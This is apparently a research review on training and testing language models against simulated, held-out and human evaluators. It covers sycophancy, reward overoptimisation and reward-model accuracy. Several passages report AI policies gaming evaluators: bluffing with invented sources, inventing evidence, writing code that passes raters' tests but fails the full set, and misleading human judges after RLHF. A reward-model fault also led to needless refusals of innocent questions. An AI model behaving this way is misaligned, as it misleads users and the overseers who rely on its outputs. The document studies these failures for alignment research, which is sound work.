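| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first column, which Harris and colleagues call the false-positive rate, appears to show false positives as a share of all answers, since the untrained model's two figures add up to exactly 100%. If so, a model that always agreed would score about 50%, and the first three models accepted nearly every wrong sum.

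The 21.6% is an average over nine runs that differed only in their random seed. In six runs, the policy learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic. The reported mean and spread are about what six runs near 10% and three a little above 40% would produce. The method therefore worked well in most runs, but a developer should expect some to fail.

The unseen range also influenced which version of the policy Harris and colleagues kept. Every 50 training steps, they tested the policy at s = 0.25 and used the results to choose. They didn't train on those answers, but choosing a version that does well at 0.25 favours one that will also do well at 0.

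*Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, an earlier forum post about the work, says that the arithmetic result depended heavily on tuning. Putting the label in bold, expressing it as a percentage and rewarding the policy for varying its answers early in training all helped. The post also acknowledges that having only two possible answers may have limited generalisation, and that a task like this is not the best demonstration of why labels might work better than training only on the strictest part of the data. Here, that would mean dropping every example with s above 1, after which honesty would always earn the highest reward and no label would be needed. Harris and colleagues don't include this comparison.

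### A political test with a new answer

In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues did test the model on something that training never rewarded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses to political prompts from strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative perspectives. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these responses, with labels describing the perspectives. In the test, the label described an unbiased evaluator, which had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the fine-tuned model treated opposing sides evenly across 1,350 pairs of prompts.

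The model with correct labels was even-handed on 64.8% of the pairs, compared with 49.8% for the model without labels and 49.4% for the one with shuffled labels. However, the model without fine-tuning scored 82.0% when given the same unbiased instruction, though it refused more often than any of the fine-tuned models. Training on slanted text without labels lowered the score by about 32 points, and adding correct labels reduced that drop by 15 points.

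A commenter on the forum post had made this objection to an earlier version of the experiment, saying that the method might only restore an ability that fine-tuning had destroyed. The authors agreed that this was technically true, but argued that any demonstration will have a similar problem. The method is meant for situations where no adequate evaluator exists, but researchers need one to show that it worked. They therefore have to train as if they lacked the evaluator they will later use for the test. This is a reasonable defence, and Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments need the same pretence. But it means that such experiments can only demonstrate kinds of good judgment that somebody already has.

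The commenter also asked whether the method extrapolates to a better evaluator or only interpolates between familiar ones. The authors replied that it does both. It interpolates because the unbiased position lies between left and right, and it extrapolates because that position has less bias than any training example. A policy could do fairly well by blending the two moderate perspectives. This is harder than applying a threshold to a number but much easier than meeting a standard outside the range of the training data.

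The writer and the grader are closely related models. Harris and colleagues warn that the grader may have favoured the writer's style, and they treat the results as indicating only the direction of the effect. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole 15-point gap, because all three fine-tuned models were trained on the same Claude-written responses, so a general preference for Claude's style should have raised all their scores. No person judged the outputs, and Harris and colleagues want later work to include human graders. They describe both experiments as proofs of concept on short, simple tasks.

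### Does the model read the label or use it as a code?

The same commenter asked whether the policy understands what a label means or only uses it to infer "some hidden variable about the evaluator". In the arithmetic experiment, "Suggestibility Level = 40%" could work as an arbitrary code, with low numbers marking the examples in which honesty is rewarded. The commenter suggested replacing the labels with random identifiers or a bare number. If a bare number worked just as well, the policy did not need the word "suggestibility". The authors called this interesting and instead proposed comparing arbitrary labels with meaningful ones, but the later paper reports no such test.

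How well the method generalizes depends on whether the policy treats evaluator labels as codes or uses their meaning. A policy that treats them as codes may handle a number slightly outside the training range, but it has no basis for responding to a description of a new kind of evaluator, such as "a panel of mathematicians with a week to check your work". A policy that uses their meaning might respond sensibly to that description.

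The forum post contains some evidence for each possibility. Labels such as "very high", "high" and "medium" also generalised fairly well, though not as well as finer percentages. If the words in the test were new to the policy, the policy must have used their meaning. But false agreement rose slightly as the label approached 0%, and a policy that understood suggestibility would have no reason to become less honest with a stricter evaluator. The authors were unsure of the cause and suggested that generalisation might weaken with distance from the training range.

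Another risk is that a policy that can interpret the label can also treat it as false. If the label describes an evaluator that could not exist, the policy may behave as it would for the evaluators it has encountered. Harris and colleagues expect the label to have some influence anyway, but say they are uncertain.

### Swapping the training and test judges

Using a different model as the held-out evaluator is a harder test than changing a setting. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained AI agents to do tasks with simulated tools. One user asked for an increase in a patient's diabetes medication without giving the new dose. Before safety training, the agent guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record. Afterwards, it asked for the dose.

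Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored thousands of attempts for safety and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. Plaut turned each judge's scores into pairs of better and worse attempts. He then trained separate copies of four open models on each judge's pairs using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy towards the better attempts without a separate reward model. The other judge then scored each trained agent. Plaut swapped the judges to make sure that the agents had learned general notions of safety and helpfulness and "not just the quirks of a particular evaluator".

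The table averages Plaut's safety scores over the four models, for the training runs that allowed the agents to change more.

| Training | Trained on GPT-5 mini, judged by Qwen | Trained on Qwen, judged by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 1.13 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.82 | 1.14 |
| Safety only | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.55 | 1.94 |

Safety training raised the score by about one point with both judges, so the improvement is not a quirk of either one. Plaut's main finding is that 84% of the safety gain, measured against agents trained only for helpfulness, survived later helpfulness training. That figure averages the two judges' scores. It is about 102% using Qwen's scores alone and 72% using GPT-5 mini's. Most of the gain survived with both judges, but only GPT-5 mini's scores suggest that the later helpfulness training made the agents any less safe.

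It is unclear whether the training data or the test judge caused this difference, because both changed together. If both judges had scored every agent, Plaut could have separated the two causes and measured how much of each gain was specific to the training judge. The judges also shared a prompt and a prepared list of possible risks for each task, so both could miss a risk that the list left out, and no human raters scored the agents.

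A held-out model is most useful when its scores differ from the training evaluator's. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a single model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method, MAESTRO, concentrates training on the mixtures of goals on which the model currently does worst. After comparing MAESTRO with other methods, they rescored the same responses with reward models that none of the methods had used in training. MAESTRO still ranked first, but another method, Rewards-in-Context, fell far behind. Lee and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context had fitted particular reward models instead of the goals those models were meant to measure.

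The rescoring also exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward model used to train on one of the datasets. When the instructions strongly favoured harmlessness, the policies refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model rewarded these refusals and the held-out one penalised them. Every method had learned to refuse such questions, so the fault gave none of them an advantage, and a study that looked only at the ranking could have missed it.

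The held-out model was right about yogurt, but not because it was held out. If the researchers had trained on that model and tested with the other, the test would have rewarded needless refusals. Disagreement between the evaluators shows which responses to check, but a person has to read them to decide which evaluator is wrong.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) includes some human evidence of this kind. The study improved a research agent's prompt, and on 12 tasks the gain was 0.069 according to the original judge and 0.129 according to Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different model family. One author had labelled a small set of citations without seeing the original judge's decisions. Claude matched the author's labels for whether a source was relevant in 91.1% of cases, compared with 77.8% for the original judge. This is a reason to take Claude's larger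 figure seriously, although the labels came from only one person.

Without such a check, success with an unseen judge may only mean that a policy has learned to mislead judges in general. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that some policies did well with a gold-standard judge and on a widely used benchmark by producing outputs that mislead judges.

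### Testing with new people

The best-known test with held-out people is in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to supply the training data and the main evaluations. They also hired a separate group from the same staffing companies who did not take the screening test and supplied no training data. These held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labellers did.

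In a second test of their reward models, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by people in the held-out group, only slightly below the 72.4% for people in the training groups. There was little room to do better, because two training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

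These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of a few contractors. They are weaker evidence about the wider public. The held-out labellers skipped the screening test, which could have made them a more varied group, but they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened labellers did. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users, and questions on which people disagree, need more study.

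InstructGPT was trained on feedback from people, so its test only covers transfer from one group of people to another. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tests a larger change, from simulated users to real ones. Its model is given a few of a user's choices between pairs of answers, then writes a new answer to suit that user. The researchers trained it on simulated users, with a language model making the choices, and compared its answers with those of the same model before this training.

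| Who judged the answers | Win rate over the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Simulated users from training, on film and book reviews | 80.4% |
| Simulated users between those types, on reviews | 73.6% |
| New simulated users, on general questions | 82.6% |
| 50 people, on general questions | 68.2% |

The first three rows involve changes of setting, since two have new users but all three use the same scoring procedure. Moving from simulated users to people lowered the score on general questions by 14 points. The advantage over the 50% that an untrained model would score against itself fell from 32.6 points to 18.2, so a little over half of it remained. The simulation correctly predicted that people would prefer the personalised answers, but overestimated how often.

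Part of the reason may be that Singh and colleagues made their simulated users more consistent than people are. Each user began as a short description. If the description didn't settle a choice between two answers, a language model chose one at random and added a detail to the description to keep later choices consistent with it. This reduced the average uncertainty about a choice from the equivalent of a 66–34 split to the equivalent of about a 97–3 split. The researchers also discarded comparisons in which reversing the order of the answers changed the choice, and regenerated data when the users disagreed with one another too much.

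Singh and colleagues consider this consistency crucial for transfer to real users, and they may well be right, since a model can learn little from random choices. But a procedure that makes simulated users more useful for training can also make them lenient evaluators. The human test was also narrow. It used harmless questions of the kind a recommendation service might answer, and the researchers deliberately left out personalisation based on values, where people's preferences are more likely to conflict.

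### What a single number leaves out

Real raters don't come with an accurate label. In the arithmetic experiment, the label matched the reward exactly, and shuffling the labels removed the whole benefit. A developer describing real people would be somewhere in between. Suppose a label is right with probability p and otherwise random. For a wrong sum labelled s, the average reward for agreeing is then ps + (1 − p), because a random s averages 1. The advantage of honesty falls from 1 − s to

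p(1 − s)

At s = 0.5, a label that is right half the time reduces honesty's reward advantage from 0.5 to 0.25. Honesty still gets the highest reward, but the policy has a weaker signal to learn from, and a third of the runs failed even with perfect labels.

Harris and colleagues' simulated raters also differ only in how suggestible they are. A real rater might catch every wrong sum but accept doubtful political claims, so a single figure such as "20% suggestible" would not describe that rater on both subjects. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a similar limit in robotics. Its main experiments used an error-free scripted teacher, and a further one used labels from a crowd of people. The paper suggests that a crowd may have several distinct patterns of preference, which algorithms designed for a single annotator may struggle to capture.

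People also change how they rate, sometimes because researchers ask them to. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. People may also respond to the policy's behaviour, checking more carefully after they discover that a chatbot has approved a wrong sum, or no longer checking if they find it reliable. In the arithmetic experiment, the policy's earlier answers had no effect on s. Simulating a rater who learns from being misled would require lowering s each time the rater caught the policy agreeing with a mistake.

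## Does agreement with humans survive training?

Researchers usually measure an evaluator's agreement with people on a fixed set of outputs, collected before training begins. Training then leads the policy to produce more of whatever the evaluator overrates, including kinds of output that hardly appeared in the original test. So even an accurate measurement of agreement can poorly predict how people will rate the finished policy.

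### How 90% agreement can disappear

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are bluffs, which back a false claim with an invented source. People check the sources and give every bluff 0 out of 10. A simulated evaluator can't check them and gives every bluff 10. The evaluator and people give identical scores to the other answers, and those scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10.

If a researcher draws two answers at random, the evaluator and people disagree about which is better only when exactly one is a bluff. This happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs, so they agree on 90.5%. (Two bluffs count as agreement, because the evaluator scores them equally and so do people.)

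If the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, it keeps a bluff whenever it has written at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^n. The last column of the table shows how often the evaluator and people agree when they compare the kept answer with a randomly drawn answer.

| Answers written (n) | Kept answers that are bluffs | Evaluator's average score | People's average score | Agreement |
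|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.3 | 4.8 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 19% | 8.4 | 6.5 | 78.3% |
| 16 | 56% | 9.7 | 4.1 | 44.6% |
| 64 | 96% | 10.0 | 0.4 | 8.4% |

The average score people give the answers rises at first, because the evaluator judges ordinary answers correctly, and then collapses as bluffs replace them. Gao and colleagues' laws describe the same rise and fall. The evaluator hasn't changed, and it would still agree with people on 90.5% of the original pairs.

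Measuring agreement again after training reveals the problem if the researcher compares kept answers with answers from the untrained chatbot, but not if the researcher compares kept answers only with one another. At n = 64, two kept answers are nearly always both bluffs, and comparing only those would show about 93% agreement, slightly more than before.

Dai and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. Training made unfamiliar responses more common, and a proxy agreed with a gold model less often on those responses.

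Errors do much less damage when they don't favour any particular kind of output. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, consider an evaluator whose score is the true score plus independent noise, with both following a bell curve. If the true scores have variance σr² and the noise has variance σ², selecting outputs for a high evaluator score also raises the true score, by this share of the evaluator's gain:

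real share of the gain = σr² / (σr² + σ²)

They worked out numerically how this share depends on the evaluator's accuracy, meaning how often it picks the truly better of two outputs. The relationship also has a simple exact form:

real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

The real share is 90% at 90% accuracy, 50% at 75%, and only 21% at 65%. But the true score never falls in this model, however hard the policy optimises. The evaluator in the bluffing example is also about 90% accurate, yet optimising against it destroys nearly all the value of the answers. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, because it counts errors without measuring whether a policy can learn to trigger them.

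### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Several studies have tested whether an evaluator's accuracy on fixed data predicts the quality of a policy trained with it. The most direct test with people is in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark.

The researchers chose nine popular reward models that had done well on an earlier benchmark, RewardBench. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the researchers paired it with another response from a randomly drawn rank. They then trained one copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation.

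The trained copies were tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and users cast 12,190 votes over six days. The original Llama model scored 1178 on the site's chess-style rating scale, and the best trained copy scored 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the original. Five of the nine copies scored above the original. The other four scored two to six points below it, well within the margin of error, so their reward models produced no improvement that people could detect.

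The best predictor of the human result was how often a reward model agreed with individual human votes on pairs of responses. Overall, the new benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results, while RewardBench scores had a negative correlation. Frick and colleagues also had each reward model rank 20 existing chatbots and compared its ranking with the human one. The closeness of the match had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy.

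An evaluator can rank finished models much as people do and still be a poor one to train on, as AlpacaFarm's noisy pool was. A high rank correlation alone is therefore not enough evidence that a simulator is suitable for training. A ranking averages over many comparisons, so errors on individual pairs can cancel, but in training the policy learns from each error.

A more accurate reward model can produce a lower-scoring policy, as happened with the two InternLM2 models among the nine. On questions with checkable answers, the 20-billion-parameter version identified the correct response 63% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter version 60%. But the policy trained with the larger model scored 1173, and the one trained with the smaller model scored 1204, a difference larger than the margins of error.

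A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, such as hard prompts or mathematics, also predicted the human result better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, as the chatbot in the example exploits a fault that affects only 5% of its answers.

The study included only nine reward models, so its correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many possible predictors. The human votes in the benchmark also came from Chatbot Arena, so they predicted the judgments of a similar group of people on similar prompts. The training was also a fairly weak test, because the reward models scored only responses from the untrained Llama. No copy could generate new outputs during training and be pushed further toward the ones that scored well. Frick and colleagues warn that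 results could differ with algorithms such as PPO, which do allow this.

### Studies with another model as the truth

Wen, Lou and colleagues tested PPO, but with a reward model in place of people. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 8B model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured the success of a policy trained on a proxy as

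(gain in gold score from training on the proxy) / (gain in gold score from training on the gold model)

If training directly on the gold model would raise the gold score by four points, and training on the proxy raises it by three, the ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.75.

A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. On mathematics prompts, accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-n result but only 0.15 with the PPO result.

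The choice of test pairs also mattered. Accuracy was most informative on pairs that contrasted middling responses with poor ones for best-of-n sampling, and very good responses with middling ones for PPO. PPO moves a policy further, so it matters more that the proxy is right about the high-scoring responses the policy ends up writing.

These correlations may be higher than they would be if human judgments were the ground truth, because all ten reward models started from the same network and could share its faults.

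Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a similar difference between the two kinds of optimisation, this time judging the policies by their performance on benchmark tasks. In their test, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling but predicted the results of PPO less reliably. A reward model built from a different line of models than the policy could produce a much worse policy than its score suggested. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers against simply choosing the highest-scoring reward model.

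One response is to design better tests of accuracy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that existing benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of trained policies, and looked for designs that better predict overoptimisation. They recommend comparing responses that differ in little except correctness, making many comparisons, and collecting responses from a variety of models. But designs that correlated extremely strongly with overoptimisation were worse at predicting some other results. They conclude that the degree of overoptimisation is useful for designing a benchmark but shouldn't be its only goal.

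*R-Align* (2026) checks the reasons a judge gives as well as its verdict. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained policies' performance, while a score that also required sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. Part of the difference may come from the choice of judges, whose accuracy varied too little (from about 73% to 76%) to predict much.

Raychev and colleagues' study of creative writing found that the more accurate kind of judge usually produced worse policies. The same was true of successive versions of one judge, which reasons before giving its verdict. It agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of story pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the gold model preferred the policy trained with the earlier version. Training the judge also gave no lasting protection against overoptimisation. In another run, the policy trained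 with a fully trained reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, by which point a policy trained with an unmodified version of the judge was rated 542.

It is hard to tell which model failed here. Raychev and colleagues had measured the gold model's agreement with Reddit votes on a fixed set of stories written by people, but they did not check whether it still matched readers' preferences on stories written by the trained policies. If its agreement with readers fell during training, people might have preferred some of the policies it rated lower.

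Only one of the four studies below had people judge the trained policies.

| Study | Who or what judged the policies | How well accuracy predicted the result |
|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | People | Correlation of 0.77 for the new benchmark, negative for RewardBench |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | Another reward model | Rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n, 0.61 for PPO |
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark tasks | Well for best-of-n, less reliably for PPO |
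| Raychev and colleagues | A gold model trained on Reddit votes | The more accurate kind of judge gave worse policies in seven of eight settings |

This imbalance seems common. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that studies linking a reward model's accuracy to later results often rely on indirect measures, such as verdicts from a general-purpose language model. Studies that do so can show that one model's agreement with another breaks down easily during training, but they can't show how fast a model's agreement with people declines.

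### When training misleads people

All of this treats human judgment as the standard a policy should meet, but people also make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answer. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers trained the models with PPO, then asked people to judge whether outputs from before and after training were correct.

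The 35 people hired for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The reading models were trained with one of two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so a program was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for the problem.

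| Task and source of reward | Human error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, people ended up less accurate than chance.

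Carelessness by the raters doesn't seem to explain this. People used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test a rater wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but failed the first test the rater tried.

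### Why a simulator that knows the answer would miss this

If a researcher replaced these raters with a scripted teacher that had the right answers, it would reject every wrong answer, however persuasive. If the researcher used it only to test the trained models, its scores would correctly show that they were no more accurate than before, but not that people had become more likely to believe the models' mistakes.

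When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded models only for correct outputs, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. A researcher who trained models with a simulated evaluator that reliably recognizes correct outputs would likewise see most of the misleading behavior disappear. But that success would come from an evaluator without the weakness under study, which is that people sometimes accept convincing wrong answers.

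A less knowledgeable simulator can be a better substitute for people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues based their programming reward on two simple tests because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. Two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, so the reward predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did. Training on this reward also produced programs that misled people. As in the prover-verifier games, the results carried over to people because the simulated evaluator shared a limitation with them.

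There is serious doubt about how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, and the policy saw only the beginning, which in almost nine cases out of ten did not contain enough information to settle the question. Because the policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, persuasive writing was the main way to earn reward.

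Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, using full passages, a newer language model and prompts that asked for reasoning before an answer. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but other features of the setup may have contributed to the original decline.

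The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because real raters often can't check long documents. That is true of many raters, but the people in this study had the passage. The reward model therefore had less information than the people it stood in for, and outputs optimized to score well with it still misled them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The recorded errors are still good evidence that people are vulnerable to such outputs, but much weaker evidence that a well-built training process would produce them.

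Later work gives other reasons to take the vulnerability seriously. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared Claude with human persuaders who were paid to succeed. Claude raised people's accuracy on quiz questions more than the humans did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for a wrong one. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models on 1,121 persuasion games, each with a fixed set of evidence, and rewarded them only for changing a listener's belief. This training made several misleading strategies much more common, including inventing evidence. The result is a warning about what models learn when only approval is rewarded, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has effects this strong.

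### Faults on either side

The earlier notation treats h, the average human score, as the target. To include human mistakes, let t be an output's true quality and e the error that people make on average. Then

h = t + e

f = t + e + c

A simulator that always gives the right answer has f = t, so its common error c is −e. It disagrees with people exactly where they are wrong, so it measures quality well but predicts human approval poorly.

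What training does with a fault depends on who has it.

| Who overrates the output | Training on the simulator | Training on people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the simulator | Produces more of it, and people object | Gives no reason to produce it |
| Only people | Gives no reason to produce it, so the method looks safe | Produces more of it, and people approve |
| Both | Produces more of it, and people approve | Produces more of it, and the simulator approves |

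A fault in the first row makes simulated training look worse than training with people would be, if people evaluate the result. If only another model evaluates it, the fault can go unnoticed, because model judges often share weaknesses, like those that policies exploited in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A new judge's agreement with people on ordinary outputs would not show whether it had the same weaknesses.

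The second row is more dangerous for safety research, because the simulation gives a clean result and nobody has an obvious reason to doubt it. This supports the asymmetry argument for caution about methods that pass a simulated test. However, that argument tends to leave out false failures, which can be caused by faults that only the simulator has.

Flattery seems to belong at least partly in the third row. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that people and preference models both sometimes chose a convincing answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view over a correct one. Optimising against a preference model also sometimes made outputs less truthful. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that prompted language models favoured flattery much more often than people did, so the match isn't exact. Where people and models do share the fault, a simulator that copies people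 well will approve the same bad answers, so high agreement after training won't show that the answers are good.

Detecting a fault that the simulator shares with the usual raters requires a standard that comes from neither. In the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. The raters who accepted 65% of the wrong answers had read the same passages but had only three minutes. Whether a human check catches a shared fault therefore depends on how much time and information the raters have, as well as how many there are.

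## Testing a simulated result with a small human sample

A researcher who suspects that a simulator's errors favour one method can ask people to rate some of the same outputs. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using such ratings. The paper is about behavioural research, where researchers increasingly use language models to simulate participants in surveys and experiments.

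In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers match in one setting, then rely on simulated answers alone in a related one. In statistical calibration, they collect some human answers in the setting they care about and use them to correct the simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues accept the heuristic approach for exploratory work, such as choosing which hypotheses to test on people, but argue that it can't rule out systematic bias. In one study they cite, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published experiments. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, so the high reproduction rate may partly reflect a tendency to find effects whether or not people show them.

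Most human checks in alignment research are heuristic in this sense. AlpacaFarm's rank correlation of 0.98 is a reason to trust its simulator on a new method, but it doesn't correct the result if the simulator is wrong about that method.

### Correcting the simulated gap

The basic correction needs simulated ratings of many outputs and human ratings of a small random sample of them:

corrected score = average simulated score over many outputs + average of (human score − simulated score) over a few

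If f = h + c, the second term estimates −c. Adding it removes the shared error c, which averaging over more simulated evaluators does not remove, and the researcher doesn't need to know what causes the error.

To compare two methods, the researcher applies the same formula to the difference between their scores on each prompt. The figures below are invented.

| Ratings | Prompts | Average lead of A over B, in points |
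|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all prompts | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| Simulated, prompts that people also rated | 200 | 0.5 |
| Human, same prompts | 200 | −0.1 |
| Human minus simulated, same prompts | 200 | −0.6 |
| Corrected | | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |

If the human-minus-simulated difference has a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, the corrected lead has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.48 to 0.08. Method A no longer appears better, but 200 prompts are too few to show that B is better. With 800 prompts and the same averages, the interval would be about −0.34 to −0.06, which would be evidence that B is better.

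People have to rate outputs from both methods, because estimating the correction on A and applying it to B would assume that c(A) equals c(B), which is in doubt. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives this as one reason comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one.

A small difference in how the simulator treats the two methods can reverse a result. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a judge that recognises 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. A change to a system raises its share of good outputs by two percentage points, to 65%. If the judge treated both versions alike, it would report a gain of 1.7 points. But if it recognises only 87% of the new version's good outputs, the extra misses lower the measured share by 1.95 points (3% of 65%), and the judge reports a loss of 0.25 points. Judging more outputs would make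 this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

### How many human labels a simulator saves

The correction is worth making only if it needs fewer human labels than a study without a simulator. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, work this out for the win rate between two models. They start with the human average and adjust it according to whether the sampled outputs happened to get unusually high simulated scores:

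corrected score = human average − α × (simulated average on the same outputs − simulated average on all outputs)

Setting α to 1 gives the basic correction. The best α depends on ρ, the correlation between human and simulated ratings of the same items. With that α and plenty of simulated ratings, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times what it would be with human labels alone. A correlation of 0.6 therefore reduces the variance by 36%, so 640 human labels combined with simulated ratings give the same precision as 1,000 human labels alone.

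The table shows the number of labels needed to match 1,000 human labels used alone. The last column assumes that human and simulated ratings vary equally.

| Correlation ρ | Variance removed with the best α | Labels needed with the best α | Labels needed with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 12% | 878 | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 640 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 | 200 |

With a correlation of 0.35, the basic correction is worse than ignoring the simulator. The weighted version should be at least as good as ignoring it, although researchers have to estimate α from the human labels they collect. This introduces a small bias, which Zhou and colleagues consider negligible.

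In their experiments, an off-the-shelf evaluator saved up to 12.2% of human labels. Fine-tuning it on existing human judgments of other models raised the maximum to 24.8%. By the formula, these savings correspond to correlations of only about 0.35 and 0.5. At these maximum savings, estimating a win rate to within one percentage point would still take about 8,400 human comparisons with the off-the-shelf evaluator and 7,200 with the fine-tuned one, instead of 9,600 with neither.

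AlpacaFarm's 0.98 correlation can't be used in this formula to estimate how many labels its simulator would save. The formula requires the correlation between ratings of single items, and the 0.98 is between rankings of whole methods.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on the saving in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They assume that each output is either right or wrong, that the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and that the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under these assumptions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so no unbiased correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half, however many simulated verdicts it uses.

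Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 questions, and a judge marks 90 of its answers correctly. The judge makes ten mistakes and the model also makes ten, so even a judge that catches every wrong answer raises as many false alarms. The saving depends on where the judge's mistakes fall:

| The judge's ten mistakes | ρ² | Human labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten right answers marked wrong | 0.44 | 556 |
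| Five of each kind | 0.20 | 802 |
| Ten wrong answers marked right | 0 | 1,000 |

All three judges agree with the truth on 90% of answers. The last one marks every answer as correct, so its verdicts don't show which answers are wrong.

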